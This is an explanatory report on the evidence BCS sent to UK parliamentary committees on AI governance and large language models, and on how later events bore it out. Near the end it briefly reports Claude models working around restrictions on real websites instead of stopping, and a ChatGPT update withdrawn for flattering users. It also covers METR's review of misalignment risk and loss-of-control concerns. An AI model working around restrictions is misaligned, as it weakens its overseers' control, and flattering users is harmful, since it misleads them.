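# BCS evidence to the UK Parliament on AI governance and large language models, 2022–2023

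## What were the two inquiries, and what did BCS send them?

BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, is the United Kingdom's professional body for computing. In November 2022, it sent written evidence to a House of Commons committee studying how the country governs artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2023, it sent written evidence to a House of Lords committee studying large language models (LLMs). These systems learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language, and they underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. Between the two submissions, OpenAI released ChatGPT and the government published its main policy paper on AI regulation, so BCS had not necessarily changed its mind where the submissions differ.

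### BCS and the committees

BCS, formerly the British Computer Society, is a registered charity whose Royal Charter commits it to advancing the education and practice of computing for the public's benefit. BCS (2022) told the Commons that it had over 60,000 members, including practitioners, businesses, academics and students, and that it accredited computing degrees at more than ninety universities. Its Lords evidence, *Capabilities and Trends of Large Language Models* (Nyamande, 2023), gave figures of 70,000 members and ninety-eight universities. BCS also offers qualifications for IT professionals and ordinary computer users, so it has an institutional interest in the value of the professional credentials it recommends.

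BCS draws much of its technical expertise from members of its specialist groups, which cover subjects such as AI, law, software testing and information security. A Fellows Technical Advisory Group of just over twenty senior members writes about emerging technology, and its work contributed directly to the Lords evidence.

A select committee is a group of MPs or peers that chooses a subject within its remit and publishes a list of questions about it. Anyone may answer in writing by a deadline. The committee normally publishes the answers, each under a reference number, and invites some people to give evidence in person. It then reports to its House with recommendations. The government has to reply to the recommendations but does not have to follow them.

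The Commons committee scrutinises the spending, administration and policy of the department responsible for science and technology. The Lords committee covers the media, digital matters and the creative industries.

### The policy under examination

The government promised in its National AI Strategy of September 2021 to consult on rules for AI. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport published the proposals on 18 July 2022 in *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022). The department noted that Britain had no law written for AI, only a patchwork of laws made for other purposes. Businesses found these laws hard to navigate, regulators' remits overlapped, and their powers differed. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office can fine an organisation that breaches data protection law, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission cannot fine one that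 breaches equality law.

The European Union was proposing to regulate AI through a single law with a relatively fixed definition of the technology. The department thought that too blunt. It preferred to regulate particular uses of AI and to have existing regulators interpret a common set of principles in their own sectors. The law firm Freshfields counted six principles in *New UK proposals for AI regulation*. Regulators would focus on high risks rather than hypothetical ones, and would try guidance or voluntary measures first. The principles would initially have no statutory force. Nadine Dorries, then the secretary of state, described the aim in her foreword as a "proportionate, light-touch and forward-looking" framework. BCS took up "light-touch" as a term of approval in its own replies.

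Dorries promised a White Paper, the government's formal statement of policy, by the end of 2022. It came on 29 March 2023, after two changes of prime minister and a reorganisation that moved AI policy to a new ministry. This was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), usually called the AI White Paper. It kept the 2022 design and settled on five principles:

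- safety, along with security and robustness
- transparency and explainability, to a degree that suits the case
- fairness
- accountability, backed by proper governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful AI decision and obtain a remedy

Existing regulators would apply these principles without a new law or a new AI regulator. The department expected to give regulators a legal duty to "have due regard" to the principles later, but said it would drop the idea if the voluntary version worked. The clearest change from 2022 was in central coordination. The earlier paper had proposed only a small coordinating layer, and many respondents wanted more, so the White Paper added central functions inside government. These included monitoring the framework, assessing risks across the economy, scanning for new developments and supporting "sandboxes", in which firms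 try out new products under a regulator's supervision.

### Two overlapping inquiries

The Commons committee opened its inquiry between these two policy papers, and the Lords committee opened its inquiry after the second. The dates below come mostly from UK Parliament's inquiry records, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* and *Large language models*.

| | Commons inquiry | Lords inquiry |
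| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Governance of AI | Large language models |
| Opened | 20 October 2022 | 7 July 2023 |
| Deadline for written evidence | 25 November 2022 | 5 September 2023 |
| BCS evidence | 25 November 2022 (GAI0022) | September 2023 (LLM0094) |
| First hearing | 25 January 2023 | 12 September 2023 |
| Reports | 31 August 2023 (interim), 28 May 2024 (final) | 2 February 2024 |
| First government reply | 16 November 2023 | 2 May 2024 |

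The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records the first hearing of the Commons inquiry. The committee added "Innovation" to its name during 2023, to match the new ministry. By the summer it was writing about a technology that hardly anyone outside the field had used when it called for evidence. Its interim report, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), opens with a paragraph that ChatGPT wrote in response to a one-line prompt. By the time of the interim report, the committee had published over 100 written submissions and heard from 24 people. It continued taking oral evidence until December 2023 and issued its final report two days before Parliament dissolved for the 2024 general election.

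The Lords inquiry was shorter and narrower. Its members asked what should happen over the next one to three years to prepare the UK for LLMs. They also asked contributors to forecast the technology over three years, so an answer written in September 2023 had to look ahead to September 2026. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) drew on 41 expert witnesses and over 900 pages of written evidence. Peers debated the report on 21 November 2024 (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024), and the inquiry closed that day.

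BCS sent written evidence to both inquiries. None of the 24 witnesses the Commons committee had heard by the time of its interim report represented BCS, and the Lords committee lists BCS only as a written contributor. Each submission was short and one of many. The Commons evidence is eight pages long, including the front cover, and the Lords evidence is about the same length.

### The Commons evidence: November 2022

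BCS (2022) dates its Commons submission to 25 November 2022, the committee's deadline. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later.

BCS's Commons evidence dates from 2022 and its Lords evidence from 2023. The Commons evidence is easy to misdate because the inquiry ran throughout 2023 and the interim report that lists the evidence appeared that August. It does not mention ChatGPT, LLMs or any other generative AI. BCS submitted it four months before the White Paper introduced its five principles, so the "cross-sectoral principles" it approves of are the government's six from July 2022.

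The date only partly explains why BCS did not discuss LLMs. In its July 2022 proposals, the department had already asked how to protect existing rights from language models trained on text from the web. BCS focused mainly on systems that make or inform decisions about individuals, and on software in health care. It does not seem to have sent the Commons later evidence on LLMs either. The interim report lists one entry for BCS, but two for some other contributors, including Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford.

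The document names no authors. Its six sections take their headings from the committee's six questions:

1. how effective the current governance of AI is
2. what would make its use more transparent and explainable to the public
3. how public and private bodies should review decisions involving AI
4. how the UK should regulate AI, and through which bodies
5. whether the legal framework is fit for purpose
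6. what the UK can learn from other countries

Most of the answers were not new. BCS told the committee that it had derived its evidence from its reply to the July 2022 proposals, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), which has the same title as the government paper it answers. Comparing the evidence with the reply bears this out. In September BCS had asked the government to add six principles to the government's list for regulating AI, covering such things as safeguards for exceptional circumstances, unintended consequences and auditable data. The November evidence repeats these six and two other points from the reply in almost the same words, but presents them as eight things that an organisation's governance should do to make AI transparent and explainable.

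The Commons evidence refers three times to principles, or to gaps in the government's principles, that BCS has set out "in Section 1", but its Section 1 consists mainly of survey results and the list is in Section 2. The list was in Section 1 of the September reply, so the reference is probably left over from there. Reusing the reply did more harm to the answer on lessons from other countries, which doesn't describe any foreign system of regulation. That answer is largely a passage on software supply chains from the reply, to which BCS added advice to avoid tension with other countries' rules and to stay close to the EU's.

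In the November document, BCS added two surveys (one of its own members from 2018 and a YouGov poll of the public from 2020), a passage on the regulator of medical devices, and a discussion of the data protection rule on fully automated decisions. It left out most of the reply's section on professional practice, its questions about how regulators would cope with the extra work and with overlapping remits, and its worked example of a logistics company that fails an AI compliance check because nobody on its board can see how the personnel department uses the system. MPs would have found the omitted material only by following a link.

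### The Lords evidence: September 2023

The second submission has names on it. Arnoldis Nyamande, a policy manager at BCS, prepared it, and he thanks four contributors:

- Matthew Shardlow, a senior lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University
- Adrian Hopgood, a professor and member of the BCS specialist group on AI
- Adam Leon Smith, chair of the Fellows Technical Advisory Group and chief technology officer of a company called Dragonfly
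- James Davenport, a professor and a fellow of both BCS and the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications

Hopgood had also written to the Commons inquiry personally, as professor of intelligent systems at the University of Portsmouth. The committee published that submission as GAI0030, and it is not part of the BCS evidence. GAI0022 is anonymous and does not show whether he also contributed to it.

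The Lords committee asked six numbered questions and eight subsidiary ones, and BCS answered six of the fourteen. It covered how LLMs would develop over three years and how to improve confidence in such forecasts, the main opportunities and risks and how to think about them, whether the White Paper dealt adequately with LLMs, and whether regulators had the expertise and resources to respond. It did not address the effects of open-source models, the options for regulation and how they would work in practice, or the comparison with the EU, the United States and China. A committee looking for measures to recommend might have wanted a professional body's help with those topics.

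Nyamande describes the submission as building on a "flagship paper" from BCS, *Helping AI grow up without pressing 'pause'*, which responds to an open letter of March 2023 calling for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. Adam Leon Smith edited the paper with Sam De Silva, a solicitor who chaired the BCS specialist group on law, and Davenport and Hopgood contributed. Of the four people thanked in the Lords evidence, only Shardlow had not worked on it. The paper is undated, but its editors mention an event of 4 April 2023 and describe the White Paper consultation as still open. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *UK government adopts pro innovation approach in new AI white paper*, gives the consultation's closing date as 21 June, so the paper dates from the spring of 2023.

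BCS's answers on future development and risk appear to be mostly new, but its answer on the White Paper, the committee's central question about regulation, is almost entirely reused. The paragraphs in that answer on professional standards, the five principles, the pace of progress and the reasoning ability of LLMs come from *Helping AI grow up*, most of them word for word.

The paragraphs in which BCS welcomes the government's approach "but with caveats" are even older. They come from *Light touch approach to AI regulation welcomed by IT industry body*, a BCS news article about its 2022 reply. Only the closing sentence, in which BCS says it is too early to tell whether LLMs need their own rules, appears in neither source.

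It is normal for a professional body to reuse a settled position, and the government had kept enough of its 2022 design for BCS's earlier welcome to still make sense. But the Lords had asked how well the White Paper dealt with large language models. BCS's verdict on the government's principles was one it had written about an earlier set, before either the White Paper or ChatGPT existed.

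## How did BCS want AI regulated, and did Parliament agree?

BCS wanted existing regulators to oversee AI with a light touch, and organisations to earn that freedom by showing that they governed their systems well. Both parliamentary committees agreed that existing regulators should oversee AI, but they were keener than BCS to give those regulators more powers and money. In 2023 the Commons committee also asked for a new law. The government declined, and it had not introduced a general AI bill by the end of 2025.

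### Freedom with a condition

In its Commons evidence, BCS argued that organisations should be as free as possible to innovate, provided they could show that they were "ethical, competent and accountable" as measured by standards relevant to their field. BCS did not propose a licence or other advance approval, so organisations would presumably show this when a regulator asked.

BCS supported the government's July 2022 plan to rely on existing regulators and common principles, and to focus on cases with clear evidence of real risk or missed opportunities. It added that regulators should be free to take more precautions with applications that nobody had yet tried in the real world.

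It did not define "ethical, competent and accountable", or say what should happen to an organisation that fell short. Its list of eight requirements for an organisation's governance comes closest to a definition. To see what these requirements would involve, suppose a council uses a self-learning system to flag suspicious benefit claims. The system learns from past fraud investigations, and the council suspends payment on each flagged claim until an officer has looked at it.

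| BCS requirement | What the council might do |
| --- | --- |
| Safeguards for foreseeable exceptional circumstances | Plan for a wave of unusual claims after a large local employer closes |
| Evidence that it has explored and reduced unintended consequences | Check whether honest claimants stop applying |
| Compliance with standards, so that digital audit tools work | Choose a system that an auditor's software can test |
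| Auditable data in a standard form | Produce logs that a regulator can process without the supplier's help |
| Records of outputs, where necessary | Keep every flag and its outcome, to check any allegation of bias |
| Separate attention to data quality | Test the system on real claims, with their gaps and errors |
| Ability to handle international supply chains | Find out which foreign suppliers provide parts of the system |
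| Transparency and checks where the law allows exemptions | Set out what protects claimants if police use the data under an exemption |

Most of this is practical advice, but the council could not do everything on the list alone. Somebody else would have to set the standard format for audit data, and Parliament decides which exemptions exist. BCS also acknowledged that records of outputs may contain personal data, which the council would then have to protect. BCS offered the list in answer to a question about making AI more explainable to the public. The eight requirements would mainly help auditors and regulators, though, and none would oblige the council to tell a claimant why it had stopped her money.

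For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act sets some of the same requirements as BCS, including good data, activity logs and robustness. According to Parliament's final report on the Commons inquiry, the Act also requires human oversight and clear information for users, and it backs its rules with fines. BCS left open whether its own requirements should be legally binding.

### The systems that BCS called problematic

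BCS thought that some uses of AI should "trigger alarm bells". It called a system problematic when it had these attributes:

- it is automated and must process streams of data in real time
- it uses probabilistic, self-learning algorithms to inform decisions with significant consequences for people
- its use makes it difficult to uncover how decisions are reached
- the "contestability of a decision is not deterministic"
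- its decisions ultimately rely on a best judgement that requires an understanding of the broader context

The fourth attribute is obscure. It probably means that no fixed rule settles whether a challenge should succeed, so two competent reviewers could disagree.

The council's system clearly has four of the five attributes. It learns from data and affects people's income, and officers can't easily see why it flagged a particular claim. Deciding whether a claimant has a good explanation also takes judgement and some knowledge of her life, such as knowing that her income is seasonal. The system has the fifth attribute only if it has to score each claim as soon as it arrives. Claimants would face the same risk if it scored the day's claims overnight.

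BCS did not say whether a system needs all five attributes or only one, though its wording suggests all five. In that case, the council could avoid the label by switching to overnight processing. If one were enough, the label would also cover a system that adjusts traffic lights in real time. The attributes that matter most seem to be serious consequences for people and reasoning that nobody can reconstruct. Speed makes review harder, but a slow system's reasoning can be just as difficult to reconstruct.

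BCS wanted to stop problematic systems from making decisions about people "in the first place". This is close to a ban and is in tension with giving organisations as much freedom as possible. BCS believed organisations could best prevent such decisions by always following its governance principles, by which it apparently meant the eight requirements.

The larger difficulty is that the council could meet all eight requirements and still have a problematic system. Complete records and accurate data would not show how a self-learning algorithm reached its result, or reduce a matter of judgement to rules. A thorough study of unintended consequences might persuade the council to abandon the system, but BCS did not say the council would have to.

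Regulating most systems lightly and a few strictly could reconcile the two aims, and BCS did describe its approach as based on risk and context. However, it asked for extra caution only with novel and untried applications, and a system for flagging benefit claims might be neither. BCS also did not say who would have the necessary power to forbid such a system.

### Medical software, automated decisions and supply chains

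BCS preferred to have existing regulators oversee AI. In health care, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) already covered some AI because it regulates software that counts as a medical device. The government intended to widen the MHRA's role, but BCS reported that its specialists in health and care information were unsure how effective the agency's oversight of software was and thought it would need additional capabilities to regulate AI.

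BCS's main example concerned the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which wanted to publish some of its clinical guidance as logic that computers could use, such as a rule for deciding which patients need a scan. Many suppliers could then build the same rule into their products. According to BCS, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) did not distinguish between such a rule and a finished program containing it. A regulator that examines finished products one at a time could miss an error that they all share.

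This criticism is precise, but BCS gave no cases or figures to support it. The criticism also weakens BCS's general argument, because the one regulator BCS examined closely did not seem ready. Since then, according to the UK Parliament's final report, the MHRA, NICE and two other bodies have launched a joint advice service on AI, and the MHRA will require applications for new medical devices to explain how they address bias. Neither step deals with shared clinical logic.

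BCS also said that Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept in its own law after leaving the EU, was hard to interpret. The article gave people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that had legal or similarly significant effects on them, with some exceptions. BCS said this could be a general ban on such decisions or only a right to challenge them afterwards. BCS added that the protection applied only if the decision involved personal data. A system that used maps and rainfall records to decide which streets get flood defences, for example, could change people's lives without using personal data.

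Parliament has since replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, through section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. In most cases, they let an organisation make a significant decision about someone automatically if it tells the person about the decision, lets them comment on it and contest it, and provides human intervention when they ask. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. A decision counts as fully automated if no human is meaningfully involved.

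The Act settles BCS's question about whether automated decisions are banned, because it allows them for most personal data. The other gap remains, since the new articles still cover only personal data. In the invented example, the council's automatic suspension of a payment would probably count as an automated decision, even though an officer looks at the claim later. If the system used information about a claimant's disability, the tighter limits would apply.

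BCS had asked for legal protection for human review, and the Act provides it on request. The Commons committee went further in its final report, recommending that trained people always review algorithmic decisions in areas that could affect someone's rights or standing, such as recruitment and insurance.

BCS's remaining points were about other countries. BCS explained that most digital systems combine components from suppliers in several jurisdictions, who often update or replace them. Each additional component makes it harder to guarantee that the whole system works as intended. BCS described this problem well but did not say who should be liable when a component causes harm.

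BCS also wanted the UK to minimise divergence from the EU, so that British companies could compete more easily in European markets. This was hard to combine with its support for the government's plan, which deliberately avoided an EU-style law. British companies that sell AI systems in the EU have to follow the AI Act whatever the UK does, so a lighter regime at home reduces their obligations less than it might appear. The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the EU had postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

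### What changed by September 2023

BCS's view of the government's approach hardly changed after the White Paper and the arrival of ChatGPT. Nyamande qualified BCS's welcome by saying that the government should extend its principles and that organisations should meet the first two of the eight requirements from 2022, on exceptional circumstances and unintended consequences. BCS no longer mentioned the test for problematic systems, Article 22, the MHRA or the advice about the EU. It put more emphasis on technical standards, saying that organisations should adopt them as they appeared and make sure that their suppliers did too.

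Nyamande thought it was too early to judge whether LLMs needed their own rules, but he also wrote that most experts were worried by a lack of basic guard rails for using AI responsibly. These views are compatible if general rules come first and special rules for LLMs come later, if at all. But LLMs are hard to fit into a system that regulates AI by its use, because their developers supply many sectors and may not fall clearly under any one regulator. BCS did not discuss this problem.

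The Lords had also asked whether regulators had enough expertise and resources. Nyamande replied that emerging technologies involve a steep learning curve, that everyone involved should understand the basic ethical issues, and that BCS would be glad to help. He did not say whether regulators had enough of either, which made his answer less useful than BCS's comments on the MHRA ten months earlier.

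Carnegie UK (2023), a charitable foundation that had campaigned for a legal duty of care on online platforms, like BCS told the same committee that existing regulators should lead and that the UK did not need a new one for AI. But it took a firmer position than BCS and wanted companies to assess, reduce and report risks, overseen by an independent regulator with enforcement powers. Developers would be responsible for how they built a model, and organisations for how they used it.

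Carnegie UK argued that the government was wrong to wait for clear evidence of harm. It recommended a version of the precautionary principle that British officials had developed after crises such as BSE, or "mad cow disease". Under this approach, a risky activity can go ahead while the evidence is incomplete, but regulators supervise it as it develops. AI suppliers would pay for the extra work under the "polluter pays" principle. Regulators would also have legal powers to share information and cooperate, instead of relying on an informal forum.

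Carnegie UK also challenged the idea that AI lacked rules. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires anyone who designs or supplies an article for use at work to make sure that it is safe, and in 2018 the government confirmed that this covers AI software. Carnegie UK's short submission does not explain how a developer should assess the risks of a model that customers may use in thousands of ways, but it does identify who would have duties and who would enforce them. BCS, by contrast, mostly relied on organisations to adopt good practice.

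### What the committees recommended

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported in August 2023, shortly before BCS wrote to the Lords. It called reliance on existing regulators a sensible starting point, "at least initially", but warned that the White Paper's approach already risked falling behind the technology. It asked the government to check whether regulators needed new powers and called for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the parliamentary session starting that November.

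The bill could have been modest. The committee's main example of what it might contain was a duty to have due regard to the five White Paper principles, and the government had already said it might introduce that duty. The committee wanted the bill soon mainly because an election was approaching. It thought a bill introduced after the election was unlikely to become law before late 2025, and by then other countries' rules might have become the standard.

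In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee supported the government's overall approach but said that it was too slow to give regulators the tools they needed. It did not make a general AI law a main recommendation. It asked for:

- faster staffing of the central support teams
- powers for some regulators to investigate and impose sanctions
- guidelines that apply across sectors
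- a legal review of liability
- mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models

The Lords' immediate priority was to develop accredited standards and common auditing methods. This is the closest match with BCS, which had asked for standards and auditable data in 2022. But the committee disagreed with BCS about Europe. It wanted the UK to learn from the EU, the United States and China without copying any of them.

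The Commons committee was more cautious in its final report of May 2024, where it wanted the next government to "stand ready" to legislate if voluntary commitments and existing powers proved insufficient. It asked for published criteria that would trigger a decision to legislate, and for quarterly reviews of whether the technology had met them. It also rejected "harmonisation for harmonisation's sake", so its position again differed somewhat from that of BCS.

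The committee was blunter about money, calling the £10 million the government had announced to help regulators deal with AI "clearly insufficient". Split equally among the 14 regulators the government had asked for plans, it would come to about £714,000 each. The committee suggested a levy on industry, an idea much closer to Carnegie UK's than to anything in the BCS evidence.

The committee also differed from BCS on systems that nobody can explain. BCS treated opacity as a warning sign, and wanted reviewers to check whether an organisation had good governance and followed it. The committee accepted that some models will remain unexplainable, and told regulators to prioritise testing the models' outputs. In the invented example, the council could investigate a random sample of flagged and unflagged claims and compare the error rates for different groups of claimants. This might reveal a bias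 even if the council's paperwork was perfect.

But testing of this kind would not tell an individual claimant why the system had selected her, so BCS's worry about contesting decisions remains. The committee's remedy was human review, but its summary also warned that a "human in the loop" may not be an effective check on a powerful and complex model. If that is right, human review can't be the only safeguard, and BCS had some reason to want such systems kept out of certain decisions.

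### The government's response and later law

The government did not introduce the bill that the Commons committee wanted. In its reply of November 2023, quoted in UK Parliament's final report, the government said it wanted to learn about the models' capabilities and risks "rather than rushing to legislate". In December, Michelle Donelan, then the secretary of state, ruled out an AI bill before the election but told the committee that "every Government will have to legislate eventually".

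On 6 February 2024, four days after the Lords reported, the government published its response to the White Paper consultation. It kept the five principles without a statutory duty, announced the £10 million and agreed to look for gaps in regulators' powers. It said it would legislate for the most capable general-purpose models only if it concluded that existing protections were inadequate, that developers might not keep their voluntary commitments, and that existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. In April, the Financial Times reported that officials had begun work on such a law.

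Labour won the general election in July 2024 and promised in its first King's Speech to seek legislation covering the developers of the most powerful models. The Commons committee had thought that a new government might be able to pass a bill by the end of 2025, but Labour had not introduced one by then. The Data (Use and Access) Act changed the rules for automated decisions but did not turn the White Paper principles into law or create an AI regulator.

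### Did the committees use the BCS evidence?

BCS's submission (GAI0022) left little visible trace in the two reports by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Both reports list it among the written evidence, but neither cites it in a footnote, and none of the inquiry's 33 witnesses came from BCS. This is not much of a guide to the quality of the evidence, since the footnotes do not cite Carnegie UK's submission either. The committee quoted the British Standards Institution on standards and complex supply chains, which BCS had also covered.

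The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee does not cite LLM0094 in its first three chapters, which cover trends in the technology and the choice between open and closed models. BCS had predicted a move towards smaller models, and the committee made a similar prediction but credited it to the Royal Statistical Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering.

Agreement with BCS does not show that BCS had influence. The government had proposed relying on existing regulators before BCS wrote to either committee, and Google and Microsoft also told the Commons that they favoured a principles-based approach.

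## How did BCS describe the risks and future of language models, and was it right?

BCS told the Lords that LLMs were useful but unreliable, and that people might trust them too much. It named many everyday risks and left out the extreme ones. Its forecasts of how companies would use LLMs were mostly right, but it underestimated how capable the models would become, above all at reasoning.

### The risks in the Lords evidence

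Nyamande did not rank the risks he named or estimate how likely they were. The main ones were:

| Risk | What BCS told the Lords |
| --- | --- |
| False output, or "hallucination" | Chatbots had invented legal cases and made false claims about an Australian mayor and an American law professor |
| Automation bias | People tend to believe machines, so information they rely on needs verified citations |
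| Deference | LLMs learn to defer to human expertise and may reinforce a user's biases |
| Disinformation | Malicious people could use LLMs to manipulate public opinion |
| Data breaches | Weak regulation adds to the danger, as Italy's action against ChatGPT illustrated |
| Dependence | Users rely on a few large technology companies and presume that they are reliable |
| Environmental cost | Training in data centres adds to greenhouse gas emissions |
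| Poor public understanding | It leads to scaremongering and bad decisions, so everyone should learn about AI |

Several of these problems persisted. In November 2026, NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). In October, 14% of their answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The warning about deference was far-sighted. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the chatbot flatter users.

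The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee went further than BCS by estimating the size of the risks. It expected the most immediate security threats to be minor to moderate, which on its scale meant up to 200 deaths or hundreds of millions of pounds in damage. One witness, Lyric Jain of the counter-disinformation company Logically, estimated that material comparable to Russia's $10 million campaign during the 2016 US election would now cost $1,000.

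BCS thought the danger lay mainly in careless deployment. The guard rails Nyamande wanted were "governance-based rather than being technical innovations". Smith and De Silva, who edited the BCS paper containing this phrase, gave the examples of companies disclosing more about their systems and letting independent auditors examine them.

Both are sensible, but they depend on technical progress. Smith and De Silva thought it would be impossible to prevent unsafe answers without significant advances in the technology. Auditors also need reliable ways to measure what a model does. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS Evidence for Communications and Digital Lords Select Committee Inquiry* (2023) asked for £10 million to set up a Centre for AI Evaluation. The society argued that existing tests were too narrow and lacked standard criteria, and that many took place only once, before release. An AI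 system that reads medical scans, for example, has to detect disease without alarming healthy patients and work on images unlike those it learned from.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, met the same difficulty in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). The AI company Anthropic had claimed that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from pursuing unintended goals. METR's best guess was that this was right, but it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. BCS had wanted outside scrutiny of this kind, but better governance alone would not have solved the problem.

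### The extreme risks it left out

Neither BCS submission discusses weapons, loss of human control over AI, or human extinction. BCS did take a public position on extinction in an open letter, *The future of AI*. It began collecting signatures on 7 June 2023, eight days after AI researchers and developers issued a statement on the subject. The single-paragraph letter opens with the claim that "AI is not an existential threat to humanity", for which it gives no reasons, and predicts that AI will be a force for good if people make the right decisions about it. By 14 July, 1,374 people had signed, including Davenport and Adam Leon Smith, who both contributed to the Lords evidence.

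BCS argued against a pause in AI development. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, had asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Smith and De Silva replied that a pause would delay work on disease and climate change, and that some governments, companies and criminals would ignore it and gain an advantage.

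The point about delay is weak because the institute had not asked for a halt to all AI research. Smith and De Silva wrote that most of the AI having an impact was narrow in its application. Much of that work could have continued.

Compliance is a harder problem. Michael Cohen, an Oxford researcher, suggested an answer at a hearing quoted by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He asked MPs to imagine a button on Mars that was labelled "geopolitical dominance" but killed everyone. He argued that no country would race to press it if they all understood what it did. But countries do not agree that advanced AI poses such a danger, so BCS's objection still has force. Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, similarly took Anthropic's call for a worldwide pause in June 2026 seriously but thought a pause "structurally unlikely".

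Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank, and Richard Moulange, a Cambridge researcher, told the Commons inquiry about risks that BCS had left out. They warned that AI could help people develop new biological or chemical weapons, cause a conflict to escalate unintentionally, or undermine nuclear deterrence. In its summary, CLTR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry* recommends expert bodies that can find gaps between regulators, and international work on shared risks. It also recommends considering rules that cut across sectors and anticipate harm. This challenges BCS's preference for acting on clear evidence of real risk, because a regulator can learn from a few bad benefit decisions but should not wait for an engineered pandemic before it acts.

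The committees took catastrophe more seriously than BCS did, but they were not alarmed about extinction. The Lords committee defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. It thought such an event unlikely within three years but did not rule it out, and it was troubled that there were no agreed warning signs. It asked the government's AI Safety Institute to identify warning signs and publish an assessment of how a catastrophe might happen. It was closer to BCS on extinction, and called the concerns exaggerated. It was almost certain that no existential risk would materialise within three years, and thought it highly likely that none would within ten.

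In its final report, the Commons committee accepted the government's description of existential risk as "high impact but low probability". It wanted regulators to concentrate on present harms and the national security services to lead on existential risk.

Later evidence on weapons is mixed. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated its model as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) studied 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that giving some of them AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

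Loss of control has also become a practical concern. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes its Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company judged the impact minimal. Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, had already acknowledged the possibility of losing control of advanced AI in a written answer (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). This evidence makes the omission from BCS's evidence look like a mistake, though it doesn't make extinction likely.

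### What do most experts worry about?

BCS cited no survey for its claim that most experts worried about missing guard rails, not about AI being too powerful. The newest survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), offers little support for it. The 272 experts surveyed each picked the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. No area came close to a majority. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities, which is close to AI being too powerful, received 21.6%, while overreliance and unsafe use, which is close to BCS's main worry, came eighth.

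A University College London survey gives BCS's view more support. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam analysed 3,718 researchers' answers to the question "What worries you most about AI?" Only about 3% named existential risk, while nearly 25% mentioned misuse, overuse or uncritical use. However, the largest group within that 25% worried about malicious use, which is different from careless deployment. The question also asked only about people's greatest worry, so the answers don't show how many also take extinction seriously.

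Many AI researchers apparently see some risk of human extinction. In October 2023, a month after BCS wrote to the Lords, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of human extinction or something similar across four versions of the question. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. He declined to answer them, as did most of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited.

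That same month, Acharya, Krueger and colleagues (2023) warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI, but acknowledged that researchers disagreed about how such extreme risks would arise. BCS was probably right that most researchers were more worried about how people use AI than about extinction, but it was wrong to treat the two concerns as alternatives. Someone can worry most about misuse and still think a 5% chance of extinction is far too high.

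### How did the forecasts turn out?

The Lords' three-year period ended in September 2026. BCS hedged most of its predictions, but they were specific enough to check.

BCS expected incremental progress with an occasional leap. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR measured the pace by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. On largely software tasks, the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Even if each step was small, the total change was too large to call incremental.

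Smith and De Silva had gone further, calling it "somewhat misleading" to expect "too powerful" AI within even six years. Three years later, in April 2026, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but a less clear gain in finding them. Anthropic released a similar model to the public that June, with added safeguards.

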